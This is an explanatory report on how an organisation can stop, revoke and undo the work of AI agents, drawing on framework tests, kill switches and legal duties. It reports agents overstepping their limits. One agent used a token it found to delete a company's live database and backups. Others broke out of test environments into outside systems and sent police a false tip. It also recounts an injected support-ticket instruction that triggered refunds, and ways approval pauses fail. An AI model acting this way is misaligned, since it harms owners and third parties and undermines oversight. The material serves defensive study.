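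Without that evidence, no verifier can certify a service. Suppose a bank provides no list of pending instructions, no way to block them, no expiry date and no final receipt. An outside verifier can't tell whether the bank is about to make a payment or has nothing left to do. Waiting doesn't help, because the instruction has no deadline. The verdict has to remain "Indeterminate", however well the co-operative runs its own systems. The members could use the charter to limit agents' irreversible actions to services that offer at least one reliable way to close off pending work.

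### Deals made after revocation

Even a technically perfect revocation may not end the co-operative's legal obligations to a supplier that had no notice of it. This is because of apparent authority, which arises when a business has led the other party to believe that an agent can act for it. In *Drew v Nunn*, a man had let his wife buy goods on his credit from a tradesman. After he became insane, she kept ordering from the tradesman, who did not know of his condition. The court held the husband liable for the goods.

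Suppose one of the co-operative's agents has ordered packaging from the same supplier every week for a year. The members revoke its permission at noon, and at 12:01 it emails another order for 400 euros. The bank may refuse to pay, but the supplier has no reason to doubt the order and may be able to enforce it. Notifying the bank or letting the agent's lease expire wouldn't warn the supplier, because an email order doesn't require a credential.

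Courts have not settled how rules for human agents apply to AI agents, but a business is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

One proposal is a register that links every AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. All of the agent's credentials would derive from its entry. Revoking its authority would invalidate those credentials and any derived from them through delegation. Before making a deal with the agent, the other party's software would check its credential and refuse if it was invalid. A log would record the time between the legal end of the agent's authority and when it actually stopped, so that a court could establish which deals the agent made in between.

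A refusal by the supplier's own software would make it hard for the supplier to argue that it had no notice. However, the scheme can't protect the co-operative from suppliers that don't use it. Blycha and colleagues list this among its limits, along with liability that remains under common law. The revocation also has to reach the supplier's software, and this can fail in all the ways that Liu and colleagues describe. VERA's tests show that cancelling every credential along a chain of delegation could stop shared agents that someone else has validly authorised.

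In the meantime, the co-operative could take the simpler step of agreeing with its regular suppliers that an agent's order is binding only if the supplier checks the agent's credential when the order arrives. A supplier that skipped the check would then have a weaker claim. Putting this condition in the public charter might not be enough, because a supplier that has never read the charter could still argue that it had no notice.

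## Stopping work that is already under way

Revoking a credential does not necessarily stop an agent that is partway through a job. The frameworks developers use to build and run agents have separate controls that can pause a run until someone approves the next action, cancel it, or end it after a set time. Suppose one of the co-operative's agents plans to take two actions in a single step, paying a supplier 620 euros and sending it an order for next month's packaging. The framework pauses so that two members can review the payment. The order may still go out while they are reading the invoice, although they assume it is waiting too.

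### What pausing and cancelling should guarantee

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out what a reasonable operator would expect from these controls:

| Guarantee | Control | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Approval pause | No action that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the decision |
| B2 | Rejection | A rejected action never takes effect |
| B3 | Resuming after a pause | Each action takes effect at most once |
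| B4 | Cancellation or timeout | Once the operator sees that the run has stopped, it has no further effects |

Khan calls this the barrier contract. No framework formally promises it, so Khan infers it from the names of the controls and the frameworks' documentation. The contract sets no deadline for decisions, so a system that held every payment forever would satisfy it.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no AI model, so that any failure had to come from the framework. Each program recorded the moment when an action took effect. None of the six met the whole contract:

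| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
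| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval pause to test | Not tested | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes, before the framework reports the timeout |

Five of the six frameworks let parallel actions go ahead while an approval request is pending, because they run independent branches of a plan at the same time and the request pauses only its own branch. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 later actions did. The sixth framework, CrewAI, has no approval pause because it requests a person's comments only after a tool has run.

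A faster decision would not help, because in LangGraph the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it. Khan confirmed this with a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the program's scripted rejection.

LangGraph can repeat work because it restarts an interrupted step from its beginning. If an agent emails an order and then, in the same step, asks the members to approve the payment, the supplier receives the order again after they approve. LangGraph's documentation warns of this. Three of the other frameworks keep a record of finished work and don't repeat it.

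Actions that take effect after a run is cancelled often come from worker threads, which are parts of a program that do slow jobs in the background. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run is over, but the thread keeps running and can still send a payment, for example. Timeouts can fail in the same way. The OpenAI framework avoids one such failure by not letting developers set a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

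Developers might try to solve these problems by moving to Temporal, a system that lets long-running programs recover from crashes. In Khan's tests, it prevented repeated actions, but parallel actions still took effect while approval was pending. Temporal's documentation does not suggest that they would wait. A cancelled job also still took effect unless it checked in with Temporal while running, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those check-ins.

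### How often the parallel action gets through

The failure can occur only when a model requests a consequential action and at least one other action together. Khan tested four models in LangGraph, running each of three tasks 100 times per model. Earlier tests had shown that these tasks were likely to produce such requests. When a model made such a request, the program put an approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another.

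| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Every such request led to a failure, so the differences between models reflect only how often each one requested several things at once, which DeepSeek's model never did. Khan chose the tasks and the layout of the branches, so 18 per cent is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

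Khan got a very different result on ordinary tasks, when GPT-4o and a Claude model worked through τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that other researchers had written. The models made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action, and none of these also included a harmless lookup. They tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time, although GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 sets, which Claude never did.

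Whether work can be stopped partway depends heavily on the type of task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two independent actions, like releasing software and announcing the release, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. The co-operative's agents have many jobs of this kind, such as paying a bill and telling the supplier, or booking a courier and telling the customer.

An attacker can also cause the dangerous combination. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund inside a customer's support ticket. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund went out during the approval pause in all 121 cases.

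There is less evidence from real users. Khan found 13 public reports of these controls failing, including repeated work and a cancelled job that ran to completion. Five involved parallel approval requests, but none described an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to allow it. Such cases may be rare, or operators may not notice them.

### A gate that remembers what people have stopped

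Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a program outside the framework that must release each action before a tool carries it out. Every action has a run number, a key that identifies it within the run, and a marker for whether it needs approval. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

```
the run is cancelled                 → refuse
the action is already released       → refuse as a duplicate
the action is already rejected       → refuse
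the action needs approval            → hold until someone decides
none of these                        → release
```

Each rule addresses one of the failures. A thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but the first rule applies when it tries to make the payment. The second rule applies when an agent repeats a step after resuming. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause.

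The co-operative's enforcement point already holds payments above 500 euros outside the framework, so it would have caught the payment in the opening example. It would not have caught the packaging order, because Clause 7 covers only payments. SoundGate would have held the order only if someone had marked orders as needing approval. The members should therefore mark any action that makes sense only if they approve the payment.

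An invoice number is a good key for a payment because it stays the same if the agent tries again. If the software created a new key for each attempt, SoundGate would not recognise the duplicates. If the co-operative pays an invoice in two instalments, each needs its own key, or SoundGate will refuse the second. Keys apply only within one run, so two agents that received the same invoice in separate runs could both pay it. The co-operative would need its own list of paid invoices to prevent that.

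SoundGate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with it and 20 without, approving every action immediately so that only the program's own delay counted. SoundGate released all 20 actions that changed something, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds, in conversations that lasted about 37 seconds. Saving each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase it, raises the typical delay to around 10 milliseconds. The co-operative's fleet takes four actions a second, and SoundGate handled up to about 12,000 a second in this mode.

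Connecting a tool to SoundGate takes about 20 lines of code, but finding every tool that needs connecting is harder. The repair depends on complete mediation, so one forgotten tool can still make payments after someone cancels the run. Khan reduced this risk by running the tools on a restricted network where they could reach only SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails the first time anyone uses it, which alerts the developer. This covers only effects that travel over the network, so tools that change shared files or pass messages to other programs on the same computer need further restrictions.

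SoundGate can't recall a released payment once it reaches the bank. For some payments, the bank first reserves the money and later transfers it. If members approve the reservation and then reject the transfer, the money stays reserved until someone cancels the reservation.

A held action waits indefinitely unless the operator sets a limit. Khan added a timer that rejects the action when the limit passes, and SoundGate then refused even a valid approval that arrived late. The co-operative could reject payments that have waited 24 hours, which is how long an approval lasts under Clause 7(c). If a tool cannot reach SoundGate, it must treat that as a refusal.

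### OpenAI's Control Room

An operator can also cut off the model that directs the agent. OpenAI announced a system for this, called Control Room, on 9 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks work involving models across the company's research infrastructure and can stop it when a safety or security concern arises.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room can stop a running job. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job's code registers with Control Room. Control Room links the job to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run) and returns a job identifier, which the code attaches to every request for model output. Before answering a request, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control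 Room whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room returns a denial and the engine rejects the request.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because its researchers' code comes from many people and changes often. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the engines have fewer, more uniform routes to cover. Because the check is in the engine, a stop works even if the job's own code ignores it.

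Revocation can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engines store recent permissions instead of checking every request. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying it is working to reduce the delay to zero. That would probably require a fresh check for each request or a fast way to cancel stored permissions on every engine. At the co-operative's rate of work, 35 seconds would allow 140 more actions, about seven of them irreversible.

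If Control Room goes down, it fails closed, meaning that models don't get permission to run. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this applied at launch to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models started outside the system, because Control Room can't stop a model whose engine never requests its permission.

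A stopped job gets no more output from the model, but its code keeps running. If the model has already output a request to send an email, that code could still send it. Control Room also doesn't prevent a model from attempting something dangerous. It covers only research, and OpenAI has separate controls for the models its customers use.

OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. CIOL adds that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction to stop.

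### The run that took two and a half hours to stop

The time before that instruction can be far longer. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training broke the limits on its network access. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued until someone shut it down by hand, about two and a half hours after the breach. According to OpenAI, quoted by NDTV, the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and this led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it.

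A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its most serious alerts would page the safety, security and research teams. It expected the teams to pause the activity if they could not conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Mediafax reports that the monitoring had not rated all such incidents as severe as OpenAI expected, so the September alert may not have triggered the 30-minute rule. If it did, the teams missed the deadline by well over an hour.

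Control Room would have solved part of this problem. A monitoring system can now order a stop directly, and a person who decides to stop a run no longer has to work out how. But Control Room can't determine whether an alert justifies stopping, and people who assume the automatic stop has worked may not check. In two and a half hours, the co-operative's fleet would take 36,000 actions, 1,800 of them irreversible.

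### What a kill switch reaches

People use the term "kill switch" for controls that act at different points. Unleash, a company that sells software for turning application features on and off, presents the kill switch as one part of managing features. It cites 2025 outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare, neither involving AI, as cases where engineers couldn't turn off a faulty change within seconds. A switch like this could turn off the co-operative's payment feature while its agents keep answering customers, but it works only where the program checks the switch.

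| Where the stop acts | Example | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's Control Room | New output from the model | The job's own code, and actions the model has already requested |
| Feature | Unleash's switches | Parts of the program that check the switch | Every other part |
| Device | Killing the agent's processes on its computer | Programs on that computer | Queued requests and helpers on other computers |
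| Network | Khan's restricted network | New connections to outside services | Changes to local files, and requests that have already left |
| Identity | Revoking the agent's credentials | New requests to services that check them | Work that those services have already accepted |
| Action | Khan's SoundGate | Any action that passes through it | Actions that take another route |

These controls work best together. Suppose an agent has asked a helper on another computer to pay an invoice. Cutting off the agent's model stops it from making new plans, but the helper can still pay the invoice. Stopping payments at the bank blocks that payment, but the agent can still try something else. The co-operative should block irreversible actions first, because that limits the damage immediately, and then cut off the models and cancel the remaining jobs. The members would still need evidence from each gateway,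 as in stages C4 and C5 of Liu and colleagues' scheme, before treating the stop as complete.

### Legal duties to be able to stop

The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require AI companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Alex Goryachev (2026) adds on a personal blog that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill was with the House Committee on Homeland Security in early September 2026. A co-operative that only runs agents on another company's models would probably have no duties under the bill, but its agents would still stop if the government ordered the developer to shut the model down.

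Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This requirement does not yet apply, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

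Paying suppliers is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent that allocated work among couriers based on their past behaviour might, because the Act lists some systems for managing workers as high-risk. Separately, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, a power Goryachev describes as already in force. A regulator could use this power to deal with a dangerous model, but it would be far too slow to stop a fleet of agents that is making bad payments.

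None of these laws would tell the co-operative's members who should press the button at two in the morning. Their charter could, in a new clause with invented figures:

> 8. Emergency stop. (a) Any one member named in Schedule A may stop an agent or the whole fleet, and need not give a reason at the time. (b) A named member who receives an alert and cannot confirm within ten minutes that it is false must stop the agents concerned. (c) Only two named members acting together may restart them, after checking every unfinished job. (d) The members hold a stand-down drill every three months.

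Paragraph (b) follows OpenAI's rule but shortens the deadline, since the fleet takes 7,200 actions in half an hour and 2,400 in ten minutes. It also requires a member who is unsure to stop the agents, which removes the doubt that prolonged the September run.

### Rehearsing a stop

A stand-down drill is a rehearsal in which people actually stop the agents. Reading the procedure is not enough, as Summer Yue discovered when she could not stop her email agent from her phone. A useful drill would have a named member who is not a programmer stop the agents, and would measure the time from the alert to the agents' last effect.

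The drill should also reproduce the failures that Khan found. The co-operative could have an agent start a slow test payment of one cent to the co-operative's second account, stop the fleet before the payment goes through, and check the bank's records instead of its dashboard. After restarting the fleet, the members should check that the agent has not repeated anything it did before the stop. They could also run a drill with the policy service switched off to find out whether the enforcement points fail closed.

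Stopping a system can itself cause harm, which is a serious objection to both drills and quick stops. If the co-operative's couriers carry prescriptions, a stop could leave patients without medicine. It could also leave work half done, with goods ordered and no one booked to collect them. The danger is greater in a hospital or a power network, where people may depend on the system every minute. A central switch can also break, or an attacker can use it. When Control Room fails, research stops, which OpenAI can tolerate more easily than a hospital could.

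The members can reduce this harm by stopping only some of the agents' work. They could suspend payments and new orders while agents continue to answer customers and cancel mistaken bookings. Throttling, which the American bill also mentions, would slow the agents enough for people to check their actions. For the co-operative, the "safe state" in the European law might mean that existing deliveries continue, no more money leaves the account, and urgent requests go to a person by phone.

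Exceptions make a stop weaker. An attacker who controls an agent could misuse any action the agent is still allowed to take, perhaps by cancelling every booking. When the members no longer trust the agents at all, they have to stop everything, which is safe only if people can take over the essential work. The co-operative would need a current list of urgent deliveries that members can read without the agents, and couriers' phone numbers on paper. Drills would show whether a few members can manage with these for an hour. If they can't, whoever receives the next alert will have good reason to hesitate before stopping the agents.

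## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping the fleet does not recover money that an agent has already paid to the wrong supplier. Whether the members can undo an action depends on what kind of effect it had and how soon they act.

### Three kinds of effect

An effect is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, for instance by putting back a file's previous text. It is compensable if a second action can offset the first, as a refund offsets a payment. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as with a disclosed secret or a message that someone has read.

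Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever makes the repair must already have the power to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. An action can therefore change kind as time passes and people rely on it, as these invented examples show:

| Action | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
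|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | While the payment waits in the co-operative's own queue | Once the supplier has the money and is willing to refund it | Once the supplier has disappeared with it |
| Booking a courier | Until the free cancellation period ends | Once the courier has set out and charges a fee | Once the courier has left the parcel at the wrong address |
| Emailing a customer | While the email is in the outbox | Once the customer has read a wrong price and accepts a discount | Once the customer has read someone else's address |
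| Deleting a booking list | While a full copy exists | While staff can rebuild it from emails and invoices | Once nobody has the information |

Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 115 as irreversible and 31 as exactly restorable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones and 67 were more severe, partly because of different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change.

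People also can't tell from a tool's name whether its action can be undone. In one of their experiments, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in the version of Safari they tested. None of the three restored text in a more elaborate editor. Their software treats any unknown tool as irreversible, and the co-operative should do the same until someone has tested the undo.

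### Restoring a saved copy

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), takes snapshots as it works and logs each file it creates, modifies or deletes, so a user can undo a mistake with one command. The log covers only file changes the agent makes with its own tools.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy work that people have done since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit one paragraph of a file and then changed a different paragraph themselves. Restoring the whole file erased the later change every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. If the co-operative restored last night's database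 to remove one bad booking, it would also lose every booking customers had made today.

Agents can become less cautious when they know an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested requests based on a mistake, such as a request to deactivate an account because its owner had no projects, when the records showed one. When the researchers added a tool for restoring accounts and told 13 agents about it, those that had previously held back went ahead more often. Of the 12 agents that acted despite the contradictory record, 11 told the user about the contradiction in at most half of those runs, and a user who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to undo the action.

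### Compensating in reverse order

Many effects happen in other organisations' systems, where the co-operative has no snapshot to restore. Programmers often handle these with a saga, a method from 1987 that splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

Suppose an agent has this job:

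| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order packaging for 280 euros | Cancel the order |
| 2 | Book a courier to collect it | Cancel the booking for a fee of 15 euros |
| 3 | Pay the supplier | Request a refund |
| 4 | Email customers their delivery dates | None |

After step 3, the supplier reports that the packaging is out of stock. The software requests the refund, cancels the courier and then cancels the order. Working backwards keeps the order open while the supplier processes a refund that refers to it. The co-operative loses 15 euros, so the saga has not restored the earlier state. The email is the last step because nothing can fully compensate for it, and in this case no customer receives a wrong date.

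*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. RAC logs every tool call and looks up its compensating action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". After a failure, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC is at least 1.5 to 8 times faster and more economical than methods such as *SagaLLM* (2025), in which a model plans the recovery. But if RAC finds no compensating action, it assumes that the tool had no side effects, which would be wrong for an email. The co-operative's software should instead stop and alert a person. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a way to reverse an action before it runs, and refuses the action if reversal is too unlikely to work.

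A compensating action, such as a refund, needs its own permission. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation that can itself fail, and *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation for it. After a revocation, an agent that has lost access to the bank or the courier company can no longer request refunds or cancel bookings. The members could keep a separate credential for those two purposes and use it themselves.

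Other agents may also have built on the original action. If a second agent has added its own parcels to the courier booking, cancelling the booking would disrupt their delivery too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of interference among the complications of rollback.

### When nobody knows whether the action happened

Software has to determine whether a payment went through before compensating for it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a service completes an action but its confirmation gets lost. It ran each of 12 tasks, in areas such as payments, messaging and cloud storage, once normally and once with this fault.

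Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7 per cent of cases. Simply retrying caused duplicate effects in 53.3 per cent of trials. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse, recovering with simple retries in 21.5 per cent of the cases they could otherwise handle.

Recovery depended mostly on whether the services could detect repeated requests. When every service used identifiers to recognise and ignore repeats, the commercial models' recovery rate rose to 97.2 per cent and duplicates disappeared. The rate rose to only 33.2 per cent when some services didn't recognise the identifiers. Before letting agents retry requests, the co-operative should therefore ask its bank and suppliers whether they detect duplicates.

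Identifiers did not help when the fault occurred partway through a multi-part change. In four tasks of this kind, retrying never led to recovery. Checking the state before retrying succeeded in 25.9 per cent of cases, and all of those successes were in one task.

### Holding an effect back

The simplest way to undo an email is to cancel it before it is sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets an agent make refundable bookings immediately but holds the confirmation email until all the bookings have succeeded. If one fails, the software cancels the others and discards the email.

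In simulated customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) without leaving stray effects. Six alternatives, including a plain saga, managed at most 7 per cent. Restoring a saved state and replaying the work completed 16 tasks, but this method can't recall an email. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This works only if someone has correctly marked the email tool as irreversible.

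A holding period similarly delays an action, but for a fixed time, so that people can object even if every step has succeeded. The co-operative might hold payments to new suppliers for a day. The wait is useful only if someone reviews the queue, and it also delays legitimate work. The fleet takes 12 irreversible actions a minute, so holding all of them for an hour would keep about 720 waiting at any time.

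### Checking permission at the last moment

An approval can lapse while an action is waiting, so Santos-Grueiro proposes rechecking it at the commit boundary. The same paper lists 17 security advisories about approval flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as when someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it.

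Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would notice such changes on their own. The instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and the researcher changed the approval or one of the conditions partway through the task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Two smaller models went ahead in 10 and 15 runs despite the notice.

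A service that makes the check itself doesn't need the agent to notice. It has to check and act in one indivisible step, as with the shared budgets that MasuGate protects. It must also check that all the evidence belongs to the same approval. Suppose two members approve an invoice, the supplier amends it, and the members approve the new version but then withdraw that second approval. Without this check, the service could combine the first approval, which nobody withdrew, with the amended invoice and let the payment through. Santos-Grueiro's software rejects this combination. It added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

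An outside bank can't see the co-operative's approvals in this way. For separate services, Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use reservation that authorises one exact action and soon expires. Like any lease, the reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of how an agent deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

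According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in his company's test environment. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. One call deleted the database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

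Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, says the customer got all its data back from off-site backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation, dated 27 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and a two-day recovery. According to Crane's post, Railway still could not tell him after more than 30 hours whether it could recover the data, but by then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps.

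Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process did not make that option obvious. When some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, he replied that he hadn't given it access and that the agent had found it, according to Information Age.

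A holding period, like any other check, has to cover every way of taking the action. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both.

PocketOS recovered from copies that the agent's call had not destroyed. An agent must not be able to change or delete rollback copies, even with a credential it finds on a computer. The co-operative could let its agents add backups to a separate account but not change or delete them, and keep the credential for deleting them off every machine the agents use. No agent should be able to shorten a holding period.

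The members also shouldn't count on their provider's emergency copies. After another customer lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (Railway, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Having some backups may not be enough. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July, and that backups saved only part of the data. The co-operative should practise restoring its own copy and check that nothing is missing.

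### Correcting the record

People who reverse an effect should keep the record of it, though they may be tempted to delete it. Suppose an agent pays a supplier 620 euros without approval and the supplier refunds it. The accounts should show both the payment and the refund, with a note linking them. If someone deleted the payment, the refund would look like income, and the members could not count how often agents had broken Clause 7. The supplier's records would still show both transactions. Zhu and Wang write that irreversible effects that came before a revocation "remain historical facts".

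A permanent log can conflict with the duty to delete personal data. In Mandato, the proxy described earlier, Racioppi deals with this by letting the log store a hash of a sensitive detail instead of the detail itself. Someone who still has the original can show that it matches the hash, but the log doesn't reveal the detail.

Sometimes the members will want to keep the effect. The 620 euros may have bought packaging they needed and would have approved. In the law of agency, a person can ratify an unauthorised act, which means approving it afterwards and becoming bound by it. Mandato provides for this with a signed record that approves an earlier action the software had refused or held. The software adds this record to the log without changing the original entry, so a reader can see that the approval came later.

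Ratification would undermine Clause 7 if members used it routinely, because agents could spend first and get approval later. Members also face pressure to approve a purchase once the goods have arrived. The charter could make ratification at least as demanding as approval:

> 9. Corrections and ratification. (a) Nobody may delete or alter an entry in the log or the accounts. A correction is a new entry that identifies the old one. (b) Two members named in Schedule A may ratify an unauthorised action within seven days, giving their reasons in writing. (c) Ratification covers that action only. It does not change any rule or restore any permission.

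Members who don't want to ratify a purchase should tell the supplier promptly and leave the goods unused, since a court may treat keeping and using them as approval.

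## How quickly people notice and decide

A holding period or a refund helps the co-operative only if someone notices the wrong payment in time. Before a revocation begins, people have to notice a problem, understand it, decide whether to stop it, and give the order. Good records from several incidents in 2026 show how long these steps take, and a large experiment measured how often people miss a danger that is right in front of them.

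### Weeks and months before anyone noticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers then searched their old records and found other incidents they had missed. The table shows how long a developer took to learn of an incident and how much longer it took to tell the organisation affected.

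| Incident | Date | Time to discovery | Further time to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during security tests | From April | About three months for the earliest | 3 days |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems in a similar test | January | About seven months | No date published |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during security tests | May | Two to three months | No date published |
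| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian health statistics portal | 19 June | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 72 days | 9 days |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its search on 23 July, had found three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs the search had overlooked. The runs behind the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to step in.

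Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The four-month delay given in some accounts is the time to this public confirmation. The company that ran the tests says it told the AI developers earlier, in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

The Australian dates come from documents that the government tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August and emailed the government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. News reports often say 84 because they count from 18 June, the date in the United States. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime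 minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Both dates for the false tip come from a police statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The affected organisations did no better at noticing. The first two that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had also failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Philadelphia tip went to spam and never reached a detective, and the police did not know that an AI model had sent it.

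These cases probably exaggerate the usual delay, because most came from searches for problems that everyone had missed. A problem that someone spots within minutes is less likely to be reported publicly. The co-operative might also notice a wrong payment sooner, since its members see the bank balance and suppliers complain when they are not paid. An email that discloses a customer's address might go unnoticed for much longer.

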